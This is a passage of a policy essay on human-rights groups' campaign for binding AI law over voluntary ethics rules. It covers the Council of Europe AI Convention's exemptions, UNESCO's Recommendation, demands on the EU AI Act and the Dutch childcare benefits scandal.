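# Human-rights groups' case for binding AI law and against voluntary rules

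## From ethics principles to the demand for law, 2018–2021

Human-rights organisations entered the debate over governing artificial intelligence (AI) around 2018, as public bodies and companies began to use machine learning to sort, score and identify people. These organisations include Access Now, Amnesty International, European Digital Rights (EDRi) and the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which all argue that AI needs enforceable law grounded in human rights. They believe ethics principles and company pledges do little for a person whom a system has wrongly refused a loan or a welfare benefit. Defenders of voluntary standards answer that more governments can agree on such standards, and sooner, and that the standards often prepare the way for law.

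Much of the argument depends on the difference between soft law and binding law. Soft law consists of recommendations, principles and pledges that states or companies accept without a legal duty to comply. Binding law consists of rules in a treaty or statute that create legal duties, though enforcing those duties depends on courts, regulators and remedies. A state signs a treaty to signal that it intends to join, and later ratifies it to take on its obligations. Canada, for example, has signed the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, and CAIDP is still urging it to ratify, as CAIDP's founder Marc Rotenberg (2026) set out in *Internationalization vs. Sovereignty in AI Governance*.

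### The four organisations

Access Now is an international digital-rights organisation that lobbies governments and UN bodies and runs RightsCon, an annual conference on technology and human rights. AI was a key topic at the 2018 conference, according to Access Now's *Human Rights in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*.

Amnesty International is much older and larger, and technology is only one part of its work investigating abuses and campaigning against them. In *The Crucial Task of Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Nolan, Maryam and Kleinman write that Amnesty's technology staff want binding regulation that holds companies to account and lets victims seek justice.

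EDRi, a Brussels-based network of digital-rights groups, mostly influences EU legislation. Amnesty International's *EU: Artificial Intelligence rulebook fails to stop proliferation of abusive technologies* notes that EDRi led the civil-society coalition on the EU AI Act and that Amnesty was a member.

CAIDP, which Rotenberg founded in 2020, is closer to a research and training institute. Its policy clinics teach volunteers from more than 120 countries, who then help write an annual ranking of national AI policies. It advises the Council of Europe, the EU and UNESCO. It also uses existing law, filing a complaint with the US Federal Trade Commission in 2023 about Zoom's use of AI and a court brief in July 2026 supporting a California law on the transparency of training data.

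### The boom in ethics guidelines

The demand for law grew partly out of frustration with the many ethics documents already published. *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) mapped the principles that companies, research institutions and public bodies had issued. It found 84 documents, 88% of them from after 2016, according to a summary in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*. Private companies had produced 22.6% and government agencies 21.4%. More than a third came from the United States and the United Kingdom combined. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) later counted 117 documents from 2015 to 2020, with companies publishing the most.

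The documents converged on five principles: transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence (avoiding harm), responsibility, and privacy. No principle appeared in all 84 documents, and Jobin and colleagues found that the drafters disagreed about what the five meant, whom they applied to and how to put them into practice. This disagreement supports the complaint that the guidelines were vague. The study compared texts, so it cannot show whether the guidelines changed what anyone built.

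The best-known European example was the "Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI", published in April 2019 by an expert group that the European Commission had appointed. In Access Now's *Laying down the law on AI*, Fanny Hidvegi, who represented the organisation in the group, and her colleague Daniel Leufer welcomed the guidelines' values and their basis in fundamental rights, but called the guidelines only a first step. The guidelines were voluntary. They defined trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, but Hidvegi and Leufer complained that the document omitted the legal part entirely. Business representatives also held a majority in the group, and civil society had only a handful of seats. Hidvegi and Leufer accepted open-ended ethical reflection, but only after a developer had met every legal and human-rights requirement.

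The expert group answered some of this criticism by arguing that law often lags behind technology and ethics can offer guidance in the meantime. It put speed first and never meant the guidelines to replace regulation, on which it made separate recommendations that June. *Why do emerging AI guidelines emphasize "ethics" over human rights?*, a commentary on the website OpenGlobalRights, reported this defence but still judged the guidelines a missed opportunity. It mainly argued that "fairness" has no agreed content, whereas human rights law has a method for weighing competing interests. Under that law's three-part test, a restriction on a right must have a basis in law, pursue a legitimate aim, and be necessary and proportionate to that aim.

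If a police force wants to scan every face in a public square, a judge can apply the three-part test by asking which statute permits the scanning, what crime the police hope to solve, and whether they could find the suspect without scanning everyone else. Asking whether the scanning is fair settles very little. Judges will still disagree about proportionality, but the police have to obey the ruling.

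### Two declarations and a parliamentary verdict

Amnesty and Access Now had already tried to center the debate on human rights law. On 16 May 2018, at the opening of RightsCon in Toronto, they launched the Toronto Declaration, on equality and non-discrimination in machine learning. More than 30 experts had worked on the draft the day before, and Human Rights Watch and the Wikimedia Foundation endorsed it at launch (Access Now 2018). The Declaration was based on the premise that the relevant law already existed. *Human rights and AI*, on the Declaration's website, describes ethical principles as "not universal, measurable or enforceable" and human rights as "ethics codified with law".

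The final text, which Amnesty International published as *The Toronto Declaration* (2021), places most duties on states. It says governments should investigate systems for discrimination before buying or building them, and keep testing them in use. They should disclose where public bodies rely on machine learning and, in high-risk contexts, avoid "black box" systems, whose workings nobody can properly scrutinise. They should also regulate private companies wherever their systems put rights at risk, and must guarantee an effective remedy to anyone whose rights a system violates. The declaration adds that government measures "should be binding".

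The argument from existing law is weaker against companies, because human rights treaties bind states. Companies have what the Declaration calls a responsibility to respect rights. They are expected to meet it through human rights due diligence, a continuing process of finding, preventing and accounting for harm. That responsibility rests on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which are themselves soft law. A person can therefore invoke human rights law fairly directly against a police force, but usually needs a national statute to act against a software company. This gap is a large part of why the groups later asked for new legislation.

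Five months after Toronto, a second declaration took a different approach, proposing new rules for legislators to adopt. The *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2018) came from The Public Voice, a civil-society coalition run by EPIC, the American privacy organisation that Rotenberg then led. EPIC's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence to be Released in Brussels* (2018) reported that more than 150 experts and 40 organisations had endorsed the Guidelines before their release in Brussels on 23 October. The twelve principles are two rights, eight obligations and two prohibitions. Everyone has a right to know the factors and logic behind an AI decision about them, and to have a person make the final determination. Institutions may not run secret profiling systems, and national governments may not maintain a general-purpose score on their residents. The last principle,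 a "termination obligation", requires an institution to shut a system down once humans can no longer control it.

Rotenberg hoped to see the principles in ethical standards as well as in national law and international agreements, according to EPIC's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Announced in Brussels*. Soft law was thus acceptable from the start. CAIDP has kept the Guidelines and still accepts soft law. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025) includes the termination obligation among its policy recommendations.

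The demand for law gained official backing in October 2020 from the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of European states that is separate from the EU. Its Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, adopted two texts titled *Need for democratic governance of artificial intelligence* (2020). In Resolution 2341, it called companies' voluntary ethical principles "inadequate and insufficient tools to regulate AI", because they do not necessarily lead to democratic oversight and accountability. In Recommendation 2181, it found that soft law and self-regulation had "so far proved insufficient" to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and asked member governments to support a legally binding instrument, possibly a convention, that would cover the whole life cycle of AI systems and include means of implementation.

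CAIDP, then in its first year, publicised the finding in *COE Parliamentarians Call for Democratic Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Advocates of binding law could now point to an elected body that agreed with them. The finding is thin evidence, though, because neither text cites a case in which a voluntary code failed. It is a reasoned political judgement about where accountability comes from. The binding treaty that came later did not settle the worry. In *Protecting democracy from disruptions caused by artificial intelligence* (2026), Deborah Bergamini, the Assembly's rapporteur in 2020, concluded that efforts to make AI safe and bring it under democratic rules were still failing to keep pace.

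### The UNESCO Recommendation

While the Council of Europe was considering a treaty, UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, was drafting a non-binding worldwide text. UNESCO's 193 member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence by acclamation in November 2021. The United States, which had left the organisation in 2018, was not among them.

UNESCO (2023) summarises the Recommendation as having four values, ten principles and eleven areas for policy action. The first principle is that the use of AI must not go beyond what is necessary to achieve a legitimate aim. This resembles the three-part test, but UNESCO's summary leaves out the requirement of a basis in law. The Recommendation also opposes the use of AI for social scoring (rating people on their general conduct) and mass surveillance, and UNESCO describes it as the first international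 normative instrument to do so.

Two tools are meant to help put the text into practice. The readiness assessment, for governments, covers questions such as whether a country has laws that regulate AI, and UNESCO uses the answers to tailor its help. In the ethical impact assessment, the team building a particular system works with affected communities to identify who the system is most likely to harm, how, and whether anyone has set aside resources to prevent it.

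UNESCO's Recommendation is voluntary, as many states insisted during the negotiations. A government could join in adopting it by acclamation and then build a citywide face-recognition network without breaking any treaty, and no court could order it to stop on the basis of the Recommendation. UNESCO's constitution obliges member states to report on what they have done with its recommendations, so the government might have to describe its policy. It would also face criticism and perhaps a lower place in a ranking.

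Access Now, Amnesty and EDRi object to voluntary ethics frameworks in general more than to UNESCO's text in particular. In *Why human rights must be at the core of AI governance*, Access Now recalled the "toothless" ethics guidelines of 2018 and its own call at the time for enforceable instruments, while EDRi focused on EU legislation. The detailed criticism of UNESCO's text came from Global Partners Digital (GPD), a London-based organisation that works on human rights in digital policy. GPD followed the drafting throughout and also found much to praise.

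In *UNESCO's Draft Recommendation on ethics and AI: our thoughts* (April 2021), GPD gave reasons to take the process seriously even though the Recommendation imposed no duties or sanctions. GPD expected many states to look to soft law for guidance because no global treaty was in prospect. It also noted that UNESCO had standing from its earlier declarations on bioethics and genetic data, and that all states could take part there, while the Council of Europe and the EU were regional. Access Now's objection that ethics guidelines lack a means of enforcement still applies to the Recommendation.

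A related problem is how people harmed by AI can get a remedy. A UNESCO brochure describes an automated system that denies a bank customer a loan, leaving the customer with nobody responsible to appeal to. UNESCO says the Recommendation calls for harms to be investigated and redressed, but the customer cannot sue under it and has a remedy only if national law provides one. In its response to the first draft, GPD (2020) had pressed UNESCO to recommend that individuals be able to challenge AI decisions and that companies provide remedies in line with the UN Guiding Principles.

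In 2020 GPD also asked UNESCO to remove the terms "fairness", "moral values" and "quality of life" because they had no clear international definition. The final text kept "quality of life", with a proviso that no one's understanding of it may lead to violations of human rights. Other loose terms, such as "just" societies, had no such proviso. GPD's *UNESCO's Draft Recommendation on ethics and AI: our thoughts on the final text* (August 2021) warned that governments could read such words subjectively, in ways that conflict with their legal obligations. This worry is realistic, given the divergence that Jobin and colleagues had found between earlier guidelines.

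GPD worried most that a separate ethical framework would displace human rights law. By building one, states would imply that human rights law is unsuitable or insufficient for AI, and governments that want weaker standards could take advantage. The final text eased this concern considerably. GPD found it more firmly based on human rights law, with ethics mostly a supplement, and welcomed its call to prohibit social scoring and mass surveillance. GPD's remaining concern was narrower: the new ethical impact assessments might distract from assessments based purely on human rights. It gave no example of this happening, and it acknowledged that the ethical assessment, which UNESCO had promised to ground in human rights law, could become a useful common standard.

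### How much has the Recommendation changed?

UNESCO replies to its critics that the Recommendation influences governments even without legal force. Gabriela Ramos, then its Assistant Director-General, wrote in the 2023 brochure that the Recommendation signals the end of the "self-regulatory model", and pointed to its near-universal adoption and its tools for implementation.

CAIDP takes much the same view of the text's value. It treats the Recommendation as a standard to hold governments to, and since its 2022 edition the CAIDP Index has scored countries on implementing it. The 2026 edition scores 90 countries on twelve metrics, including implementation of the Recommendation. Presenting the results in May 2026, Rotenberg reported newly completed readiness assessments across Latin America, the Middle East and Africa, but gave no total. He also cited a regional declaration on AI ethics, made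 in Santiago in 2025, that builds on the Recommendation. He listed five new national AI laws and linked one, Peru's, to UNESCO's readiness assessment. This single case is the best evidence here that soft law can influence legislation.

A completed readiness assessment shows that a government has examined its own preparedness, but not that it has stopped any practice. China, Russia and India all belong to UNESCO, and the Index puts them in its fourth tier of five, for limited alignment with democratic values. The tiers combine all twelve metrics, so they cannot isolate the Recommendation's effect, but they suggest that joining a consensus requires little of a government.

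CAIDP, which produces the Index, is also sympathetic to UNESCO. It advises the agency, and Ramos endorsed an earlier edition of the Index and called UNESCO "proud to partner with CAIDP". The scores are based on official documents and government actions, so they show more about policy than about its effects on people, such as someone refused a loan. Canada is in the top tier even though its proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act failed in Parliament. CAIDP recommends that Canada enact that law and ratify the treaty.

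## The Council of Europe convention and its exemptions, 2019–2026

The Council of Europe's 2024 framework convention on AI (the Convention) is the first binding international treaty on the technology. Access Now, EDRi, CAIDP and Amnesty had all asked for binding law, but the first three campaigned against what the draft left out, and Amnesty added its own objections at the end.

### The negotiation

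The Council of Europe began work on the convention in 2019 by setting up a preparatory committee, CAHAI. According to the chronology in CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024), CAHAI agreed unanimously on the elements of a legal framework in December 2021, and a new Committee on Artificial Intelligence took over to write the treaty. The member governments wanted general principles, "conducive to innovation", that non-member states could also accept. The 46 member states and the EU were joined in the talks by eleven non-members, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel.

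In January 2023 the negotiating states limited the drafting to a group of potential parties, which shut out civil society. CAIDP protested alongside AlgorithmWatch, Fair Trials and Global Partners Digital, saying it had contributed to the work for more than two years. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report on the treaty (2024), 68 civil-society and industry representatives still took part as observers and could comment on the text in writing and at plenary meetings.

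Ævarsdóttir, an Icelandic parliamentarian who followed the talks for the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, was also restricted to the plenaries. In *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy* (2024), she stressed that the drafting group had settled some compromises, particularly on scope, at the very last stages and left the plenary no time for meaningful debate. So the observers could attend the plenaries, but they had little chance to influence the exemptions they cared most about.

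In July 2023 Access Now, CAIDP and others objected in a letter to the committee drafting the convention, asking for no blanket exemptions, mandatory public impact assessments and independent oversight. The letter is reproduced in EDRi's *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards* (2023). In September the Conference of International NGOs of the Council of Europe (CINGO) focused its objections on national security. The Council of Europe (2023) published a draft on 18 December, which then went into its final reading. By January CAIDP was collecting support for a public declaration.

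About 100 organisations signed the 5 March 2024 version of ECNL's *Open Letter to Council of Europe AI Convention Negotiators* (2024), including Access Now, EDRi, CAIDP and a federation of soldiers' associations. ECNL, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, is an EDRi member that represented CINGO in the talks. The letter demanded that the treaty cover the public and private sectors equally and contain no blanket exemptions for national security and defence.

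Amnesty is not on the list of signatories. Amnesty International's *Recommendations to the Parliamentary Assembly and Committee of Ministers* (2024) appeared on 11 April, nearly four weeks after the negotiating committee had finished its draft. By then, only the two bodies in the title could still intervene. The Assembly (PACE) proposed amendments a week later in its *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy* (2024). The Committee of Ministers adopted the Convention on 17 May without the changes PACE had sought to the exemptions.

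### What Article 3 covers and leaves out

Amnesty objected to the draft of Article 3, which sets the Convention's scope. Its objections still apply because the final text has the same exemptions and paragraph numbers (Council of Europe, 2024).

The Convention is strictest about the public sector. Under Article 3(1)(a), each party must apply it to AI activities by public authorities and by private actors working on their behalf. The drafters understood "public authority" to include regional and municipal bodies. A city's system for detecting welfare fraud would therefore be covered even if a software company ran it.

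Amnesty objected to how the draft convention treated federal states. Article 33 bound the central government, but on matters controlled by states or provinces, that government only had to pass the provisions on to them with "its favourable opinion". Where provinces run the police and schools, this could leave much public-sector AI outside the treaty's obligations. Amnesty wanted every level of government bound, as the UN Human Rights Committee holds for the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights.

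Article 3(1)(b) requires every party to "address risks and impacts" from private companies' AI, but lets each state choose how. A state can apply the Convention's principles and obligations to companies or take "other appropriate measures", and it must declare how it will meet the requirement. The open letter warned that letting states leave companies out would give those companies a blank check. Amnesty International wanted the treaty to apply directly to private companies because they lead most AI development.

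When it announced the adoption, the Council of Europe defended the choice as necessary because legal systems differ around the world. The legal scholar Vladislava Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, likewise links the treaty's handling of public and private actors to the setting in which states negotiated it. In the Council of Europe's explanatory report, the drafters also insisted that the duty is binding and that acknowledging a risk is not enough to fulfil it.

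But the same paragraph of the explanatory report allows "voluntary measures". A state could plausibly meet this part of a binding treaty by encouraging companies to sign a pledge, which is the kind of protection the groups had been trying to replace since 2018. I think this is the strongest objection to the Convention, because it rests on the drafters' own explanation. However, the report is not an authoritative interpretation, and the parties could later take a stricter view.

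The most detailed argument over wording concerned national security. Article 3(2) provides that a party "shall not be required to apply" the Convention to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests". Those activities must still be consistent with international law and respect the state's democratic institutions. CINGO's *Limitations Related To National Security In CoE Framework Convention on AI* proposed that negotiators either leave national security out of the treaty, so that national courts would weigh it under existing human rights law, or mention it only as a ground for restricting rights, where the restriction was established by law, necessary and proportionate.

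Amnesty likewise asked for exceptions to be made case by case and to pass the three-part test. It cited a 2020 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that a state cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security. PACE's proposed wording would have let a party restrict the Convention only where an activity was "necessary" to protect national security or defence.

The adopted wording, "related to", is much broader than PACE's "necessary". If an intelligence service wanted to run face recognition in a railway station, PACE's wording would let the government set aside the Convention's duties only if it needed the scanning to protect national security. The adopted wording requires only that the scanning relate to national security.

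The drafters replied that the exemption does not legalize anything that was previously unlawful. Security measures that interfere with rights must still pass the three-part test, because other human rights treaties require it. The Convention still covers ordinary police work unless national security is at stake, and it covers "dual-use" systems when they serve other purposes.

CINGO had anticipated part of this reply, pointing out that the European Convention on Human Rights does not bind the United States, Canada or Japan and so cannot fill the gap there. CINGO's point is good but incomplete, since it also named UN human rights treaties as the law that courts outside Europe could apply. Even in Europe, a government can exempt security systems from whatever the new treaty adds on transparency, oversight and accountability.

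The exemption for research and development is narrower than its critics suggest. Article 3(3) excludes systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Amnesty International wanted the Convention to apply clearly from the design stage because it feared that agencies would deploy harmful systems under the guise of testing. It cited a UN expert's findings on experimental technology used on migrants and refugees. But a border agency's trial of a lie detector on real asylum seekers would seem to fall within the Convention, because it could interfere with their rights.

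Amnesty's stronger objection was that the text does not specify how to assess a test's potential for harm. In practice, the developer will often make the first assessment. The drafters answer that a system must in principle comply once it is available for use, and that this requirement also covers how its makers designed and developed it.

Article 3(4) excludes national defence from the Convention. Amnesty wanted the treaty to ban autonomous weapons that humans cannot meaningfully control or that use sensors to target people, and regulate all other autonomous weapons. The drafters took the exclusion from the Council of Europe's founding Statute, which puts national defence outside the organisation's scope. They added that international law still covers military AI.

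The Statute is a serious reason for not including a weapons ban, which the Council of Europe probably could not have delivered, but a less persuasive reason for excluding every defence matter in advance. The Council's own Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) proposed deleting Article 3(4) and treating defence, like national security, as a possible ground for necessary restrictions.

### Loose duties and no court

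Amnesty also doubted that the Convention's duties were firm enough where they did apply. It complained that almost every article begins with what parties "shall" do and then weakens the duty with phrases such as "seek to ensure" or "as appropriate". Article 14 of the draft, for example, required states to ensure that systems that could significantly affect human rights were documented, but the people affected would receive the information only "where appropriate and applicable", so a person refused a loan might never see it.

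The convention left bans to each state's judgment. Article 16 of the draft asked every party to assess whether it needed a moratorium or ban on uses that it considered incompatible with human rights. Amnesty wanted the treaty itself to prohibit practices such as social scoring, predictive policing and facial recognition in public. PACE suggested a compromise that would have obliged states to set up mechanisms for imposing bans or limits. The Council of Europe's announcement in May 2024 still described parties as assessing the need for a ban, so two governments can reach opposite conclusions about the same face-recognition network.

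Amnesty's criticism of the wording is a little too sweeping. The final text uses "seek to ensure" in Article 5, on protecting democratic institutions. But Article 4, on human rights, requires measures "to ensure" that AI activities are consistent with a state's human rights obligations. The Council of Europe's explanatory report describes those as obligations of result, meaning that a state may choose its methods but must achieve the outcome.

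Article 4 is limited because it mostly refers to obligations that states already have. The drafters wrote that they did not intend to create new human rights. They also gave governments a wide choice of methods, including industry agreements and measures with no legal force, "graduated and differentiated" by the severity and probability of harm. They reasoned that AI has too many uses, and the parties too many legal traditions, for detailed common rules. They expected later instruments to deal with specific issues.

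The Convention has no court of its own, and its enforcement is political. A Conference of the Parties, made up of the states that have joined, reviews how they carry out the Convention, and each state must have an independent oversight mechanism at home. PACE wanted those national bodies to have powers to investigate and to act on complaints. Someone in a Council of Europe country who has exhausted the national courts can still go to the European Court of Human Rights, but only to argue a breach of the older European Convention on Human Rights.

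### One hiring tool under three declarations

A supermarket chain might use software to reject most job applicants before any manager reads their forms. Because the chain is private and does not act for a public authority, the Convention's effect on it depends on what the government has declared under Article 3(1)(b). Only Norway, Ukraine and the EU have made declarations, according to *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* in the Dutch government's Treaty Database.

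- **Norway** declared in 2024 that it would apply the Convention's principles and obligations to private actors. Once it ratifies, it will need measures on transparency, oversight and accountability that reach the chain's software.
- **Ukraine** chose "other appropriate measures" in 2025 and did not name any. It could pass a law on hiring software. On the drafters' reading, it might also rely on a voluntary code.
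- **The EU** declared in 2026 that it would apply the principles and obligations to companies through its AI Act. An applicant's protection therefore depends largely on what the Act requires of recruitment software. If legislators weaken the Act, they weaken the means by which the EU has promised to comply.

If a public job centre used the same software, Article 3(1)(a) would apply and the declarations would make no difference. In all three places, a rejected applicant would probably still have to sue under domestic or EU law, because the Convention binds states, not companies.

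### Is a weak treaty better than none?

The open letter's signatories drew different conclusions from their defeat. Access Now wrote that the exceptions in the Convention and the EU AI Act "make a mockery" of claims to rights-based governance. Its worst example was Israel, which had signed the treaty while, in Access Now's account, using AI targeting systems to mass-produce kill lists in Gaza. Because the Convention excludes defence, it would not restrain such systems even if Israel ratified it.

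ECNL was nearly as harsh in a guest article for EDRi, *Council of Europe approves AI Convention, but not many reasons to celebrate* (2024). It criticised the treaty's national-security exemption and imprecise duties, and doubted that anyone could enforce them. But it also promised to work for the strongest possible implementation.

PACE had given its opinion in April 2024, while ministers could still change the text. It warmly welcomed the draft but called the separate treatment of the private sector "a significant loophole". In CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty, but Concerns Remain*, the head of its European branch asked ministers to accept PACE's recommendations before adoption. The ministers left the security and defence exemptions unchanged, and CAIDP still campaigned for the treaty.

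CAIDP's *Endorse the AI Treaty!* urges countries to sign and ratify "as soon as possible" and does not discuss the exemptions. Its supporters include the president of the International Bar Association and the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who welcomed "a ground level of agreement". The groups differ most clearly over whether to endorse the treaty. CAIDP and Access Now had asked for the same changes, and when they didn't get them, CAIDP decided the treaty was still worth having.

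The best argument for CAIDP's choice is that governments can improve a treaty after joining it. PACE hoped that the Conference of the Parties would interpret the private-sector clause more strictly over time, helped by "reporting requirements and peer pressure". States can amend their declarations at any time, and the drafters expect those that choose other measures for companies to develop their approach. Parties can also add further instruments, as happened with the Council of Europe's 1981 data-protection treaty. That treaty, which CAIDP says 56 countries ratified, gained a modernising protocol 37 years later, in 2018.

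How far this could work depends on the clause. "Appropriate measures" could be read more strictly, and so could a test's "potential to interfere" with rights. The defence exclusion could not, because the treaty expressly leaves national defence out. PACE seems to have recognised this, since it relied on interpretation to improve the private-sector clause but proposed new wording for security and defence. States can also weaken their declarations, and nothing in Article 3 stops Norway from later switching to "other appropriate measures".

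There is little evidence yet either way. Two of the three declarations extend the Convention's obligations to companies, as PACE had asked, but the EU relied on an Act it had already passed. A government that changed its law to ratify would be much better evidence.

A weak treaty does limited legal harm. States keep their existing human rights obligations, and Article 3(1)(b) expressly forbids them to use the private-sector option to reduce those obligations. The risk is more political, because a government can sign the treaty, take the credit and resist anything stronger. I think ratification is worthwhile for the public-sector duties alone, provided nobody presents it as answering the groups' objections on security and defence.

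### Status in December 2026

The Convention is not yet in force. The Treaty Database listed 21 signatories and one ratification in late October 2026, and no other ratification appears to have followed by early December. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026 at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026). The European Parliament had consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

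Before the Convention can enter into force, five signatories must ratify it, including at least three Council of Europe member states, and a three-month waiting period must pass, Eunews reported. The EU's ratification counts towards the five, but the EU is not a member state, so at least three of the four ratifications still needed must come from member states. There are fifteen signatories, including Norway, Ukraine, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. No EU country has signed separately. Even if four more signatories ratified before the end of December 2026, the Convention could not enter into force before 1 April 2027.

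## What the groups want in a law, and how the EU AI Act measured up, 2021–2026

While the Council of Europe was negotiating its Convention, the EU was writing a law that would bind companies directly. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. That November, 114 organisations responded with a joint statement, *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights* (2021), which EDRi, Access Now and eight others had drafted. Amnesty and CAIDP also signed it, so it is the closest thing the four groups have to a common programme. In April 2024, Amnesty included a similar programme in its submission on the Convention and presented it as a minimum for AI law anywhere.

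### The demands

Both documents call for red lines, which are outright legal bans on uses of AI that the groups consider incompatible with human rights. Amnesty's list covers:

- biometric technology that enables mass surveillance or discriminatory targeting
- databases of faces scraped from the internet or CCTV
- predictive policing, whether the forecast names a person or a place
- social scoring
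- systems that profile migrants as security risks, or forecast their movements in order to stop them

The 2021 statement also opposed emotion recognition and systems that infer someone's character or politics from their body. Bans are meant for cases where safeguards cannot help. For example, improving the accuracy of a face-recognition network that tracks everyone who crosses a public square would only make the tracking more complete.

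Amnesty rejects blanket exemptions for policing, national security and the military, as it did for the Convention. Such exemptions could let the agencies with the most power over people escape the rules. It also opposes letting companies opt out.

For the systems that remain legal, developers would have to carry out human rights due diligence across the supply chain and the life of the product, because a buyer may not be able to see a flaw in the design. Deployers, the organisations that use a system, would have to publish a human rights impact assessment before each use and consider whether AI suits the task at all. The Commission's draft had put most of the duties on developers, but the 2021 statement called for duties on deployers because a developer cannot foresee every setting in which customers will use its product.

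Public registers are meant to prevent secret use of AI. The draft Act included a database of high-risk systems, but it would have listed the products without showing who used them, where or why. The groups wanted the database to list every deployment.

Anyone who is refused a benefit would have a right to an explanation and an effective remedy, including in court. Public-interest organisations could bring cases on their own initiative, which matters when the people affected do not know that a system has singled them out. Export limits would stop European companies from selling abroad what the law bans at home.

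These demands depend on one another and on regulators having enough staff to act. The Commission expected each member state to need 1 to 25 full-time posts for supervision, which the statement called clearly insufficient.

### Rights or risks?

The Commission's proposal sorted AI systems into four levels: banned uses, high-risk uses subject to most of the duties, systems subject to transparency duties, and everything else. This risk-based regulation scales duties to a system's estimated risk. The groups preferred rights-based regulation, which starts from what people are entitled to.

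Access Now's *The EU should regulate AI on the basis of rights, not risks* made the argument in February 2021, before the proposal appeared. Its model was the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law that gives people rights over their data and places duties on whoever uses it. The GDPR requires risk assessments in some situations, but Europe's data-protection authorities had stated that people keep their rights whatever the level of risk.

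Access Now objected mainly that a company assessing its own product has an interest in finding the risk low. A dangerous system wrongly classed as low-risk would escape proper oversight. Access Now cited software that guesses people's gender from their faces, which many consider trivial but systematically misclassifies transgender people. It wanted every system, public or private, to undergo an impact assessment, with the burden of proof on whoever wanted to build or use it.

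One argument for scaling duties to risk is that regulators have limited capacity. A spam filter and a system that scores asylum claims both process personal data, but a regulator with 25 staff would learn little from an impact assessment of the spam filter. Another argument is that risk-based duties can prevent harm. A study for the European Parliament, which Access Now quoted critically, envisaged doing this through organisational and technical measures instead of individual entitlements. This could help people who cannot use their rights because they do not know that a system has scored them.

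Some critics of the Commission's plan wanted high-risk AI to be "the exception rather than the rule". Access Now replied that the reason to identify risks is to protect rights, and that keeping the high-risk category small should not be a goal.

Access Now overstated its case when it called rights "non-negotiable", since the three-part test permits some restrictions on them, but its objection to letting companies judge which restrictions are justified is stronger.

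The two sides were closer than their slogans suggest. Access Now accepted a role for risk assessment once an impact assessment was complete. The 2021 statement called the Commission's risk-based approach "dysfunctional", but mostly asked legislators to fix it. For example, the draft allowed additions to the high-risk list only within eight fixed areas and provided no way to update the list of bans. The main disagreement is over whether a system that nobody has listed as dangerous needs an assessment by default.

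The dispute matters outside Europe because other countries may copy the Act. Leufer, in *The Pitfalls of the European Union’s Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking*, argues that the EU weakened the Act's protection of human rights by moving away from the GDPR's model. Mei and Sag (2025), in *The Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation*, dispute that EU regulation of AI is fundamentally rights-driven. They trace it to Europe's culture, politics and history, and reject the presumption that other countries that value rights should follow the EU's example. If they are right, the Act's specific duties are a better guide to the protection it offers than its references to fundamental rights.

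### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In 2013 the Dutch tax authorities, which administer childcare benefits, began using a "risk classification model" to find applications likely to contain errors. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) used the data-protection regulator's findings and parliamentary documents to reconstruct how the model worked.

The tax office developed the model by comparing correct past applications with incorrect ones. The model scored people by adding up points for several dozen risk factors, including whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. It was self-learning, so it could change how it scored people without a programmer altering it.

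The tax office automatically approved low-scoring applications. It sent those with the highest scores to an official and suspended the families' payments. The official could not see why the score was high.

The tax office could reclaim every benefit a family had received, often tens of thousands of euros, over a missing signature. If officials had labelled a parent a fraudster and the debt was over €3,000, the tax office presumed intent or gross negligence, and the parent could not repay in instalments. The tax office falsely accused tens of thousands of parents, and some lost their homes. The government resigned in January 2021, after the finance ministry had promised at least €30,000 to each parent wrongly accused.

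Ethnic minorities and low-income families suffered most. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights analysed applications from 2014 and 2018 and found that the tax office was up to twice as likely to select parents of foreign descent for checks (NL Times, *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often*, 2022).

The groups' demands would have applied at several steps:

| Step | Demand | What it could have changed |
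|---|---|---|
| Designing the model | Human rights impact assessment | The tax office would have had to justify the citizenship factor before scoring any family |
| Starting to use it | Public register | Parents, journalists and members of parliament could have known that the model existed |
| Scoring applications | Ban on using nationality or ethnicity | The citizenship factor would have been illegal |
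| Reviewing high scores | Right to an explanation | Parents could have learned what had raised their score |
| Reclaiming the money | Remedy, and standing for public-interest groups | An organisation could have challenged the model on behalf of many families |

The ban on using nationality comes from Amnesty's recommendations to the Dutch government. The red lines in Amnesty's 2024 list do not clearly cover welfare scoring, so they might have left the model legal. An impact assessment probably had the best chance of preventing harm, because it would have come first. But the tax office would have been assessing its own system, so publishing the assessment would have been essential.

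An AI law would not have prevented the whole scandal. Amnesty International acknowledged that harsh rules and rigid interpretations of the law did much of the damage. The tax office also had to recover enough money from alleged fraudsters to pay for its detection methods, which encouraged it to seize money whether or not an accusation was correct. Some of the discrimination involved only ordinary database searches. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, officials investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality.

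### What data-protection law did, and how late

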